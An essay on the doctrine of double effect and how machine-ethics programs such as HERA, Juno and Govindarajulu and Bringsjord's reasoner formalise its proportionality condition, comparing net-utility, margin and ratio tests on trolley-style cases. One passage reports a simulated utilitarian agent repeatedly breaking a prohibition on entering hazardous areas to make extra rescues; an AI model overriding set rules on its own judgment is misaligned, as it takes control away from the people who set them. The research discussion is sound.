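# Proportionality in machine versions of the doctrine of double effect

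## The doctrine of double effect and its demand for a proportionate reason

The doctrine of double effect, a principle of moral philosophy with roots in Catholic theology, holds that a person may sometimes cause serious harm, even death, as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, although causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. In a familiar example, one wartime pilot bombs civilians so that their deaths will break the enemy's will to fight, while another bombs a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, defenders of the doctrine condemn the first pilot and may excuse the second. Historians usually trace the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a man may kill an attacker in self-defence if he does not intend the death and keeps his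 force in proportion to his end. Scholars still dispute what Aquinas meant by this proportion.

Since the mid-2010s, researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral reasoning into computer systems, have written programs that apply the doctrine. Such a program, or double-effect reasoner, determines whether an action is permissible by checking the doctrine's conditions one after another. Most of the conditions can be expressed in formal logic with some effort. The requirement that the good be proportionate to the harm is harder to express, because the tradition never specified how to calculate proportion.

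### The four conditions

The Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan (1949), in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, gave the doctrine a wording that philosophers and programmers still use. A person may perform an action that he foresees will have a good effect and a bad one, provided that four conditions hold together:

1. The action in itself is "good or at least indifferent". An act that is already wrong in kind fails here, whatever good might follow from it.
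2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one. He may know that the harm is coming, but he may not aim at it.
3. The good effect does not come about "by means of the evil effect". This is the means condition, and it separates the two pilots.
4. There is "a proportionately grave reason for permitting the evil effect". This is the proportionality condition.

The means condition is strict. Jean-Pierre Gury, the nineteenth-century Jesuit with whom Mangan begins the doctrine's modern history, held that one may never do evil, however slight, to bring about good, and concluded that one may not lie even to save a life. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) gives the example of a system that could help a student pass an exam by using students' data without their consent. The misuse of the data produces the help, so the means condition rules the action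 out.

Without the fourth condition, the doctrine would permit too much. Suppose a physician treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Giving morphine is not wrong in itself, the physician may intend only to relieve the patient, and the drug relieves the pain without the death being the means. The act is still indefensible, because relieving the pain of kidney stones is not reason enough to accept a death.

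Mangan required a "proportionately grave" reason but supplied no measure of proportion. He warned that the principle is "not an inflexible rule or mathematical formula", and he admitted that moralists often reach opposite conclusions about identical cases. The New Catholic Encyclopedia words the condition slightly differently, requiring the good effect to be "sufficiently desirable to compensate" for the bad one, and the difficulty is then deciding what counts as sufficient. Readers usually take the condition to ask whether the benefit is large enough to offset the harm, which is a natural reading but doesn't specify how large the benefit must be.

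Earlier theologians tried to specify what makes a graver reason necessary. The fullest attempt that Mangan quotes is a 1647 treatise by the Salmanticenses, a group of Carmelite theologians at Salamanca. They held that the necessity must be greater when the evil is greater, when the act is closer to it, when it is more certain to follow, and when there are fewer ways to prevent it afterwards. They also thought that evils differ in kind, so a necessity that excuses permitting scandal might not excuse permitting a homicide. Because cases differ in so many ways, they judged it impossible to give more specific general rules and referred the reader to specialists in each type of case. Gury added that an agent needs a stronger reason when his right to perform the act is weaker.

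Cataldo (2022) gives a similar list in *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness*, reporting that the Catholic manuals generally recognised five standards: how bad the effect is, how far it depends on the act, how near it stands to the act, how certain it is, and how strong the obligation to prevent it is. These standards indicate when a weightier reason is needed, but not how much weightier it must be. For example, they imply that a certain death needs a weightier reason than a merely possible one, but they do not settle whether saving five people is a weighty enough reason to accept four deaths.

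A confessor or a hospital ethicist can work with guidance of this sort because they can judge each case individually. A program has to return an answer, so somebody must write a rule for the fourth condition before it runs.

### What a double-effect reasoner takes in and gives back

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes a typical design, a software library called HERA that checks a small model of a situation against several moral principles, including double effect. A human modeller first lists the actions open to the agent, such as throwing a railway switch or leaving it alone. The modeller then lists the possible effects, each with an equation for when it occurs. In the switch example, one person dies if the agent throws the switch, and five die if the agent does not. Finally, the modeller gives each action and effect a number for how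 good or bad it is, and records what the agent intends by each action.

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) presents a later version for plans of several steps, which breaks the outcome into facts. A fact is one item in the model, such as "the five are alive". The modeller gives each fact a number, and the fact is good if the number is above zero, bad if it is below zero and neutral if it is zero. Any consistency among the numbers also comes from the modeller, since the program accepts an action marked as neutral even when all its effects are marked as bad.

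A program must represent intentions separately from utilities because it cannot simply infer them from utilities. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) gives the example of winning a million dollars. This has high utility for almost everyone, yet few rational people intend to do it, since they know it is out of reach. The paper also describes two self-driving cars with the same utilities and options, each forced to hit either a human or a dog. One car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Both hit the dog, but only the car without that intention complies with the doctrine.

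The causal equations let the program check the means condition. HERA counts one fact as a cause of another if both are actual and the second would not have happened without the first. If a bad fact is a cause of a good one, the action fails this third condition. The program then reports whether the action is permissible and which conditions it meets or violates. A robot running HERA can therefore tell its user that a lie is impermissible because it would use a bad means.

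*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) gives an example in which the verdict depends on how the modeller describes the situation. A fire breaks out in the dark in a smart home, which can switch on the lights and attempt an evacuation. Dennis and Fisher gave people's safety a value of 10 and the lights being on a value of −1, for the electricity. The reasoner forbade the evacuation, even though the good outweighed the bad by 9. People needed light to see and needed to see to leave, so a bad fact (the lights being on) was a cause of a good one. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate, later effect of the lights being on, which would take the cost out of the causal chain that leads to safety. The evacuation would then satisfy the means condition, although nothing in the house itself would have changed.

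### Consequentialism and utility

Double effect is usually contrasted with consequentialism, the view that an act's rightness depends only on how good its outcome is compared with the alternatives. On that view, whether a death was a means or a side effect makes no difference in itself. "Outcome" can mean what the agent expected or what happened. In *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) built a program that distinguishes the two and tested it on a story by Jean-Paul Sartre. A prisoner lies to his interrogators about where his comrade is hiding, but the comrade happens to be where he says, and dies. Taken by itself, the lie passes when they judge it by the outcome the prisoner expected and fails when they judge it by the actual one.

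Act utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define it as the view that an action is obligatory if and only if it produces the most utility of all the competing actions. HERA's version defines permission: an agent may perform an action if no available alternative has a higher total utility. The two definitions give different results only when actions tie for the highest total, because the agent may then perform any of them but isn't obligated to perform a particular one.

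Mangan's conditions examine one act and its effects, without comparing that act with other options. Some versions of the doctrine add a limited comparison. In the New Catholic Encyclopedia's version, an agent who can get the good effect without the bad one must do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a suggestion to make the comparison explicit by requiring agents to minimise foreseen harm and consider less harmful alternatives.

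### Three kinds of scale

Anyone who uses utilities assumes that goods and harms can be given numbers, and numbers can carry more or less information. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard classification of measurement scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946).

An ordinal scale gives only an order. In Stevens's example, the hardness of minerals, a higher number means a harder stone, and any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. Likewise, we can learn from an ordinal comparison in ethics that losing a life is worse than losing a limb, but not how much worse.

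An interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, also fixes the size of differences, but its zero is a convention. The step from 10°C to 20°C equals the step from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

A ratio scale has a true zero, so multiples also make sense. Four metres is twice two metres, for example, and the ratio is the same in feet. Counting gives a ratio scale too, so the number of people who die in an accident is a ratio measure. But no one has an instrument for measuring how bad losing a limb is as a fraction of how bad death is.

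A ranking of harms is not enough to compare their sums. If a life counts as 1 and a limb as 0.4, three limbs come to 1.2, more than a life. If a limb counts as 0.3, three limbs come to 0.9, less than a life. Life ranks above limb in both cases, so the ranking alone cannot determine whether losing three limbs is worse than losing a life. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), who have written a formal model of double effect, doubt in *Embedded ethics* that the considerations in real moral decisions could even be ordered on a single scale.

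### Six cases

Suppose all the same that a life is worth 1, a limb 0.4 and a headache 0.001. These values are stipulated, and a reader who rejects them can substitute others. Six simple cases show what a rule for the fourth condition must handle. In each, the agent can act or do nothing, the outcomes are certain, and no less harmful option exists.

Two of the cases come from the philosophical literature on runaway trolleys, which Philippa Foot began in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed. In Diversion, a trolley is heading for five people who cannot escape, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, there is no side track, and the bystander can save the five only by pushing another person into the trolley's path. The other four cases vary the amounts or kinds of good in Diversion, but any deaths are still a side effect.

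| Case | Benefit | Harm | Benefit, if added up | Harm, if added up | Role of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | five people saved | one killed | 5 | 1 | side effect |
| Narrow margin | five people saved | four killed | 5 | 4 | side effect |
| Headaches | 3,000 people spared a headache | one killed | 3 | 1 | side effect |
| Limbs | three people each keep a limb | one killed | 1.2 | 1 | side effect |
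| Reversed numbers | one person saved | five killed | 1 | 5 | side effect |
| Push | five people saved | one killed | 5 | 1 | means |

Narrow margin keeps the benefit of Diversion but raises the harm from one death to four. In Headaches and Limbs, no lives are saved, and the benefit exceeds the harm only if the gains to many people are added together and compared with one person's loss. The total benefit is larger in Headaches, although each beneficiary gains far less than in Limbs. Reversed numbers swaps the amounts of benefit and harm in Diversion. Push has the same amounts as Diversion but differs in how the death contributes to the rescue. The means condition covers that difference, so Push tests whether a rule for the fourth condition responds to anything besides amounts.

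Mangan's condition is worded the same way for all six: there must be a proportionately grave reason for permitting the evil effect. Which of the six should it allow?

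## The view that good effects must outweigh bad ones in total utility

Most double-effect reasoning programs settle such cases by adding up the utilities of an action's effects. The proportionality condition holds if the total is more than zero. With the stipulated values for lives, limbs and headaches, this net-utility test gives the following results.

| Case | Total | Net-utility test |
|---|---|---|
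| Diversion | 5 − 1 = 4 | passes |
| Narrow margin | 5 − 4 = 1 | passes |
| Headaches | 3 − 1 = 2 | passes |
| Limbs | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | passes |
| Reversed numbers | 1 − 5 = −4 | fails |
| Push | 5 − 1 = 4 | passes |

Only Reversed numbers fails the test. Push passes, so the means condition has to rule it out. Many people will find Headaches the hardest result to accept, because the test lets one person die so that 3,000 others can avoid a headache. A defender could give headaches less weight, but if the weight is above zero, enough headaches would still outweigh a life.

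### The case for adding

Comparing effects in pairs is the obvious alternative to adding them up, but it works badly. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) describes an early double-effect program that compares effects this way. The program forbids an action that has both a bad effect and a good effect if the bad one involves more people. A separate rule identifies the events that an action prevents, so preventing a fatal crash counts as a good effect. Turning the trolley passes the test because it causes one death and prevents a crash that would kill five. It failed when Berreby and colleagues swapped the numbers of people on the two tracks.

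Comparing effects in pairs gives the same answer as adding them up when there is one effect on each side, but the two methods can disagree when there are more. Suppose an action saves five people in one place and kills three in each of two others. Neither group of three outnumbers the five, so the pairwise rule permits the action, although six people die to save five. The rule can also be too strict. Suppose the five people in Narrow margin are standing at separate points along the track, and the modeller enters the harm prevented as five separate crashes. The four deaths the action causes outnumber the one death in each crash, so the program forbids an action that it would permit if the five stood together. A sum gives the same answer however the modeller groups the people.

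A sum also counts every life, since each extra death lowers the total by the same amount and each extra rescue raises it. Anyone who thinks Diversion and Reversed numbers deserve different verdicts needs a rule that takes numbers into account, and addition is the simplest one.

Adding up utilities also takes little computation. In their paper on plans, Lindner and colleagues worked out how hard it is for a computer to check each principle. Checking the total utility of a finished plan doesn't require a search for a better one, so the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, which in practice usually means that the check is fast. Checking that no other plan has a higher total, as utilitarianism requires, is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows an efficient method for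 those. The means condition is also hard to check, because the program may have to try removing many combinations of effects.

A resident or a hospital committee can also read the list of values, dispute a number and see which verdicts change. Software can do part of the checking. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) describes Juno, a system that puts HERA inside a framework for model checking, in which one program examines every state that another can reach. In the paper's smart-home example, being able to see is worth 10 by default and 0 at night, when waking the residents counts as −1. The model checker can verify that changes like these leave the users' most important values intact. The paper's two reasoners are utilitarian and Kantian, but HERA's double-effect reasoner uses utilities of the same form.

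People who can read a model's values may still fail to foresee its verdicts. Dennis and Fisher use their example of a smart home that would not evacuate to argue that a stakeholder's approval of a model is not enough. But the fault in that case lay in the causal chain, which even the programmers had misjudged, and not in the arithmetic, which was easier to get right.

### HERA and the effects an action causes

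Proportionality is the fifth condition in HERA, which splits Mangan's condition on intention into two. It requires the utilities of the action's direct consequences to add up to more than zero. A consequence is direct if it would not have happened without the action, the same "but-for" test that HERA uses to identify means. HERA's utilities are whole numbers, so a modeller would have to multiply the values used here by 1,000, making a life worth 1,000, a limb 400 and a headache 1.

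Lindner and colleagues apply this to a trolley case with the same numbers as Diversion. They assign utilities of −1 to the death of the one and −5 to the death of the five, and +1 and +5 to those deaths not happening. If the agent throws the switch, the one dies and the five do not, so the total is −1 + 5 = 4. If the agent refrains, the total is 1 − 5 = −4.

Lindner and colleagues work out these totals for the utilitarian principle, which compares them, but the double-effect principle uses only the first. Throwing the switch is a but-for cause of both the one person's death and the five people's survival, so the total under the fifth condition is also 4 and the action passes.

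This verdict depends on the +5 for deaths that do not happen. HERA's formal definition of a direct consequence covers only the listed variables, and "the five do not die" is the negation of one. Without the +5, the total would be −1 and HERA would forbid throwing the switch. Lindner and colleagues report that HERA permits it, so their program must also count negations. In the version of Juno that Dennis and Fisher describe, the formula adds up only the listed consequences that come true. A modeller who used HERA's trolley model with that formula would get −1, and would have to add "the five survive" as a separate consequence to get the expected verdict.

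The but-for test also excludes harms that would have happened anyway. In another of HERA's examples, an overloaded boat is about to sink with four people aboard. If the crew throw the biggest person into the sea, he dies and the other three live. Otherwise, all four drown. Since he dies either way, throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death, so HERA leaves his death out of the sum. The total is 3 instead of 2, and HERA permits the action.

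Both totals are positive here, but in other cases the choice between them can decide the verdict. Suppose the crew could save one person only by throwing five overboard, and all six would otherwise drown. The but-for total is 1, while a total that included the five deaths would be −4. The but-for total is defensible because nobody ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been. HERA's separate Pareto principle is based on roughly the same idea.

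The same reasoning is harder to defend when the alternative cause is another person. Berreby and colleagues discuss a standard example from the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to break it if she does not. By the but-for test, Suzy's throw does not cause the breakage. If the rock had killed a person, the test would leave the death out of her total because Billy was ready to kill the same person. Berreby and colleagues instead count whatever an action actually brings about, even if something else would otherwise have done so. Their definition keeps the death in Suzy's total, but it would also count the deaths of the people thrown from the boat.

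### Adding up the final state of a plan

The planning version of HERA uses a different total. In the text, Lindner and colleagues require the action's effects to have positive utility overall, but their formal definition requires the total utility of the final state to be above zero. That total includes every fact in the state, whether or not the plan influenced it.

The difference does not matter in their trolley model, because the final state contains one dead man, worth −1, and five living ones, worth 5 together, so the total is again 4. It would matter if the model included other people. In Reversed numbers, the agent saves one person and kills five. If the model also includes ten people waiting safely on a platform, and their being alive is worth 10, the total rises from −4 to 6 and the action passes. Including ten people who have already died elsewhere would lower the total for Diversion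 from 4 to −6.

Juno's formula has the same weakness. In Dennis and Fisher's smart home, people are safe if they leave the house or if there is no danger in it. Suppose the house switches on the lights on a night when there is no fire. The total utility is 9, the same as for evacuating the house during a fire, although the lights did not make anyone safe.

A careful modeller can leave out facts that the action does not affect, but that means deciding by hand what the formula was meant to determine. Subtracting the total utility of doing nothing is more reliable. The people on the platform are alive in both outcomes, so they cancel out, and the program counts only gains and losses relative to inaction.

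Lindner and colleagues call their fifth condition "a weaker version of utilitarianism", since a plan can pass without being the best available. But it is not weaker in every case. In another HERA example, a robot is unsure whether people value cakes and deaths, so it considers several possible sets of values. In one set, both are bad, with baking a cake at −1 and killing three people at −3. The utilitarian principle permits baking because it is less bad, while the double-effect principle forbids both. A fixed threshold of zero can rule out every option when all are bad, as they may be in a real emergency.

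The planning formula calculates total utility from the final state alone. If a treatment causes a week of severe pain but the patient has recovered by the end of the plan, the pain doesn't affect the total. Lindner and colleagues leave it to the modeller to carry such facts forward, for example by adding a fact that becomes true when harm occurs and stays true afterwards.

### Condition F2 and deaths that never happen

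Govindarajulu and Bringsjord handle time explicitly. Their proportionality condition, which they label F2, is a double sum, over moments and over facts:

Σ (for each moment *y* from *t* + 1 to *H*) of [ Σ μ(*f*, *y*) for the facts *f* that the action starts − Σ μ(*f*, *y*) for the facts *f* that the action ends ] > γ

Here *t* is the moment of the action, and *H* is the time horizon, the last moment that counts. The function μ gives the utility of a fact at a given moment. The threshold γ is a fixed positive amount, set at 0.5 in the simulations, so F2 requires slightly more than a positive total. Ending a bad fact raises the total because its negative utility is subtracted. For example, if an action cures a headache with a utility of −0.001 per moment, each later moment adds 0.001 to the total.

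In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's first scenario, a trolley is heading for two people, and the agent can switch it to a track where it will kill a third person. A death has a utility of −1 at every moment from then on, and everything else has a utility of zero. They report that switching the trolley satisfies the doctrine, but the formula as written gives a different result.

Switching the trolley starts one fact that has a utility, the third person's death. The two people on the main track are alive before and after the switch, so the action neither starts a fact about them nor ends their deaths. They add nothing to the total, which is −1 for each moment after the third person's death. If "starts" covers only immediate effects, such as the trolley being on another track, the death is not counted either and the total is zero. Neither total exceeds 0.5, so switching the trolley fails F2 on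 both readings.

The program may have reached the expected verdict by comparing simulations. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran each scenario with and without the action, and they write that the simulations help to compute F2. The trolley moves one position per moment, so without the switch it hits the pair at moments 4 and 5. With the switch, it hits the third person at moment 6. If the horizon is moment 10, the pair are dead for a combined 7 + 6 = 13 moments in the first run, and the third person is dead for 5 in the second. Switching the trolley therefore gives a positive total of 8.

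A successful rescue often leaves people exactly as they were before, so its benefit appears only in comparison with what would have happened otherwise. HERA gets this comparison from its but-for test. F2 needs a baseline in the formula itself, which must subtract the utility of the world without the action from the utility of the world with it.

The modeller still has to decide what "without the action" means. If a doctor does not give one drug, she may give another or wait. A mediocre drug may have a positive total compared with waiting, but its total is negative compared with a better drug. If the baseline is always the best alternative, only an action that beats all the others can pass, and the test becomes a strict form of act utilitarianism.

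The gain also depends on the horizon. In the trolley scenario, stopping at moment 3 gives a gain of zero, since nobody has died yet in either run, while stopping at moment 20 gives a gain of 18. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that a longer horizon gives a stronger version of the doctrine. This is true of the conditions on intentions and means, since more moments give more chances to violate them, but F2 can become easier to satisfy. An operation that causes a month of pain followed by years of relief would fail with a horizon of one month and could pass with a horizon of ten years. They also allow an infinite horizon, but then a permanent mild ache would outweigh any temporary benefit, however large, because its disutility would accumulate forever.

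Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also restrict which benefits count. In a remark attached to the condition on intention, they write that F2 should still hold after removing all good effects except an intended one. Suppose a bystander in Diversion turns the trolley only to save a friend and does not care about the other four people on the track. With all five lives included, the total is 5 − 1 = 4. With only the friend's life included, it is 1 − 1 = 0, and the action fails F2. The remark does not appear in the symbolic version of the condition, so a programmer who copied only the formulas would leave it out.

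A later paper, *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021), restates the doctrine with the same requirement that an action's net utility exceed a positive amount γ.

### Three treatments and two definitions of the good

The choice of what to call good can matter more than the baseline or the horizon. In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) replaced their earlier pairwise comparison with a sum. For each event that an action causes, the program multiplies the number of people involved by the weight of their group and the weight of the relevant value or right. The group weight sets how much some people count relative to others. For example, children may count for more than adults. The program then adds up the good results and subtracts the bad ones.

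The framework also includes a purely consequentialist principle, called benefits versus costs, which forbids an action if its total utility is below zero. The program reuses this principle's verdict for the proportionality condition. A total of exactly zero therefore passes, whereas HERA requires more than zero. If an action saves one person and kills another as a side effect, HERA forbids it and this program permits it.

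Berreby and colleagues tested the framework on a doctor choosing between three experimental treatments for a serious disease, each given to 100 patients. In the first version, the good is helpfulness. Curing a patient is helpful, killing one is the opposite, and leaving one unchanged is neither. In the second, the good is respect for the right to life. All weights are 1. The totals below follow from their rules.

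| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Total by helpfulness | Total by right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

When the good is helpfulness, the doctrine forbids Alpha, because it kills more patients than it cures, and permits Beta. It forbids Gamma, which has the highest total, because 30 of Gamma's 50 cures depend on organs from the 30 patients it kills, which violates the means condition. When the good is the right to life, the doctrine still permits Beta and forbids Gamma, but it also permits Alpha.

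The reason is the 65 patients whom Alpha leaves unchanged. Under the rule for values, an event that displays neither a value nor its opposite adds nothing to the total. Under the rule for rights, every event that involves people is bad if it violates the right and good otherwise. Leaving 65 people as they were does not violate their right to life, so it adds 65 to the total, giving 15 + 65 − 20 = 60. The published results for the other principles fit this explanation. For example, act utilitarianism switches from permitting only Gamma to permitting only Alpha, as expected from the two columns of totals.

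Under this way of counting, everyone who survives adds 1, whether or not the treatment cures them, so the total is always 100 minus twice the number of deaths. A treatment that cured nobody, killed 50 patients and left the other 50 unchanged would have a total of zero. It would satisfy the proportionality condition, and none of the program's other double-effect rules would forbid it.

Adding more rights makes matters worse. Suppose the modeller adds a right to property with the same weight as the right to life. Killing 20 patients violates their right to life, which contributes −20, but not their right to property, which contributes +20, so the deaths contribute 0 to the total. Berreby and colleagues accept that an event may be good in relation to one right and bad in relation to another, but when these values are summed, each right a killer respects raises the total utility of the killing.

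A no-treatment baseline would avoid both results. The unchanged patients would add nothing to the total, because they would have been alive anyway. If the disease is not fatal, the cured patients would gain no life from the treatment, and Alpha's total by the right to life would be −20. Alpha's change of verdict comes from counting people's continued survival as a benefit of a treatment that did nothing for them, so it does not show that a concern for rights favours the treatment.

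The framework makes this error easy to find for anyone who checks, because they can trace the change of verdict to a single line in the rule for rights. That counts in favour of explicit sums.

### Counting one benefit twice

Many of these models assign one value to a death and another to its absence. In HERA's trolley model, a person's death is worth −1 and their survival is worth +1. Each person contributes only once to an option's total, so the total for acting is 4, the number of people saved minus the number killed. The total for refraining is −4. The two options therefore differ by 8, although the difference in lives is only 4, because each life counts as a death in one outcome and as a survival in the other. This doubling does not change the sign of the difference, so it has no effect on a test that only requires a positive difference, but it matters when the test requires a difference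 of a certain size.

Counting some effects twice and others once can reverse a verdict. Suppose an action saves three people and kills five. The modeller enters "the three do not die" and "the three are alive" at +3 each, but enters the five deaths only once, at −5. The total is 1, so the action passes. If everyone is counted once, the total is −2, and it fails. The two descriptions of the survivors look like separate facts in a computer model, and each passes the but-for test, so HERA's rules would not remove the duplicate.

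The same thing can happen along a causal chain. In another HERA example, a care robot lies to an elderly man, Mr Smith. His false belief motivates him to exercise, and he becomes healthy. Lindner and colleagues assign −1 to the false belief, 5 to his health, and nothing to the motivation or the exercise. The total is 4, the same as in the trolley case, and only the means condition forbids the lie. If a modeller also assigned 1 each to the motivation and the exercise, the total would be 6. But if those steps are valuable only because they lead to health, the higher total doesn't mean that Mr Smith is any better off.

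Some traditional considerations are hard to include in a sum of utilities. Of the five standards that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports from Cataldo, utilities directly represent only the badness of the effect. A programmer could represent its certainty by multiplying the utility by a probability, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their version has no mechanism for uncertainty. There is also no obvious place for how near the harm is to the act or how strong the agent's obligation to prevent it is. A modeller could make a death worth −2 when the agent has a special duty to the victim, but the number would then reflect the agent's responsibilities as well as how bad the death is.

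### Work from 2025 and 2026

No double-effect reasoner from 2025 or 2026 appears to have replaced the sum of utilities with another test of proportionality. The closest recent work either combines utility with fixed prohibitions or states the doctrine in ordinary language.

*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) takes the first approach, although its agents do not apply double effect. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, a rule prohibited agents from entering hazardous areas. A purely utilitarian agent broke the rule more often than any other because it entered those areas to make extra rescues. An agent that combined utility with the prohibition never broke the rule and still rescued more victims than the utilitarian one. In these runs, crossing a hazard took up time before the victims' deadlines, so the prohibition may have helped simply by keeping the agent away from slow routes.

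*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) takes the second approach. It includes a constitution for an AI agent that follows deontology, the family of moral theories based on duties and prohibitions. One article rules out using good outcomes to justify breaking a moral constraint. Another states the doctrine of double effect in words, calling harm as a means or an end impermissible and foreseen harm "potentially permissible". It assigns no utilities, so an agent following it would have to judge for itself when a foreseen harm is acceptable.

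## The view that benefits must exceed harms by a set margin or ratio

Suppose a rescue would save 101 people and kill 100 bystanders as a side effect. The net-utility test permits it because the total, 1, is positive. Many people would hesitate to call one extra survivor a "proportionately grave" reason for a hundred deaths. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, summarising the doctrine in ordinary language, ask for benefits that outweigh the harm "by a significant amount". On this reading, the total must exceed some threshold above zero.

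The bar also has a moral rationale, since many philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. The 100 bystanders would have been safe if the rescuer had stayed at home, while the 101 were already in danger. Under a test that requires only a positive total, a death the rescuer causes counts as no worse than a death she fails to prevent. Anyone who thinks it is worse has to give the harm more weight, and raising the bar is the simplest way to do that.

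The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a version of double effect that effectively sets two thresholds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn did not think it always wrong to harm people by deliberately involving them in a plan, but he thought such harm needs more offsetting benefit than the same harm caused indirectly. A program based on his idea might require a benefit of twice the harm in cases like Diversion and fifty times in cases like Push. Traditional versions keep the means condition absolute, so they need a threshold only for side effects.

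If *b* is the benefit and *h* the harm, a margin test requires *b* − *h* > γ, where γ is a fixed positive number. A ratio test instead requires *b* ≥ *k* × *h*, where *k* is a fixed number above 1.

### A fixed margin

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a margin, which they set at 0.5 in their trolley simulations without explaining the choice. The margin made no difference in those simulations, because every total is a whole number, and a whole number exceeds 0.5 exactly when it exceeds zero.

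With fractional values, a margin of 0.5 can change a verdict. Limbs has a total of 0.2, so it passes the net-utility test but fails this one. If all the values were multiplied by 1,000 to suit HERA, the total would be 200, and Limbs would pass with the margin still at 0.5, although nobody's stake had changed. A margin therefore needs a unit, such as "half a life", and a programmer who rescales the utilities has to rescale the margin too.

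Even when the unit is settled, a fixed margin is lax when a lot is at stake. A margin of 0.5 lives permits killing 100 people to save 101, because the net gain is one life. A margin of ten lives would rule that out but still permit killing 1,000,000 people to save 1,000,011.

A margin is too strict when little is at stake. Curing a headache with a harmless pill has a total of 0.001, which is below the margin of 0.5, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's formula makes no exception for actions without bad effects. A programmer could add such an exception, but the test would still forbid a treatment that saves a patient's limb and causes a headache, because its total is 0.4 − 0.001 = 0.399.

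Requiring a margin also removes one of the main advantages of adding, that the result does not depend on how the modeller groups the effects. If ten medical procedures each have a surplus of 0.3, a program that evaluates them one at a time forbids all ten. But if the modeller enters them as a single plan, the surplus is 3 and the program permits them all.

The choice of time horizon causes a similar problem. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's first scenario, diverting the trolley has a surplus of 8 if the horizon is moment 10 and 18 if it is moment 20. A margin of 10 would forbid the action under the shorter horizon and permit it under the longer one, though the same people live and die.

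### A fixed ratio

Setting *k* at 2 requires benefits to be at least twice the harms, which is the same as counting every harm the agent causes twice and checking that the total isn't negative. Multiplying all the utilities by 1,000 doesn't change the ratio of benefits to harms, and neither does the double counting in HERA's trolley model, which doubles both. If each of ten acts falls short of the required ratio, the ten together also fall short.

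The horizon still matters, but less as it lengthens. In the same trolley scenario, the benefit is 13 and the harm 5 at moment 10, a ratio of 2.6. At moment 20, they are 33 and 15, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio approaches 2, the number of people saved for each person killed.

The six cases come out as follows.

| Case | Surplus | Ratio | Margin of 0.5 | Ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 4 | 5 | passes | passes |
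| Narrow margin | 1 | 1.25 | passes | fails |
| Headaches | 2 | 3 | passes | passes |
| Limbs | 0.2 | 1.2 | fails | fails |
| Reversed numbers | −4 | 0.2 | fails | fails |
| Push | 4 | 5 | passes | passes |

The ratio test forbids killing four people to save five, as its supporters want. But both tests permit a death to spare 3,000 people a headache and forbid one to save three people's limbs. Most people who would distinguish these cases would judge them the other way round. Raising *k* to 4 would rule out Headaches as described, but 4,000 headaches would then be enough. A higher threshold changes how many small benefits it takes to justify a death, but does not address whether small benefits should add up at all.

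The ratio test can also forbid actions that would save many more lives than they take. If the required ratio is 2, an action that kills 100 people and saves 199 falls just short, and refusing it means that 99 more people die. A margin test would permit it, and its defenders can say that 99 lives are a significant amount by any standard. *Beyond killing one to save five*, a study of moral judgement by Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), suggests a reply in favour of the ratio test. One can see a trade of 100 lives for 200 as a hundred trades of one life for two, and consistency then requires the same verdict on the large trade as on the small one. This supports using a ratio, but not 2 in particular.

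A ratio is more sensitive than a difference to how the modeller sorts effects into benefits and harms. An operation might rid a patient of 10 units of pain and cause him 6 units of another pain. If the modeller enters these separately, the ratio is 1.67, and the operation fails if the required ratio is higher. If the modeller enters only the patient's net gain, there is a benefit of 4 and no harm, so the operation passes. The difference is 4 either way. It seems reasonable to net out gains and losses to one consenting patient, but then the program needs a rule for when netting is allowed.

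A plan can also pass a ratio test even though one of its acts would fail alone. Suppose one act saves ten people and kills one, and a separate act saves one and kills one. The second act fails a required ratio of 2, but the whole plan passes because it saves eleven and kills two. The net-utility test has the same weakness. A program can avoid it by testing each part of a plan that the agent could leave out.

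### Threshold deontology and the choice of a number

Philosophers have mostly discussed thresholds when asking whether an agent may ever break a moral prohibition to prevent a disaster. Threshold deontologists think that a prohibition holds until the consequences of obeying it become bad enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, someone may not torture an innocent person to save two others, but may do so to save a thousand. Mangan's doctrine would forbid the torture in both cases because it is a means to saving the others. But the doctrine's fourth condition could also include a threshold, which the benefit would have to reach before the agent may permit a harmful side effect.

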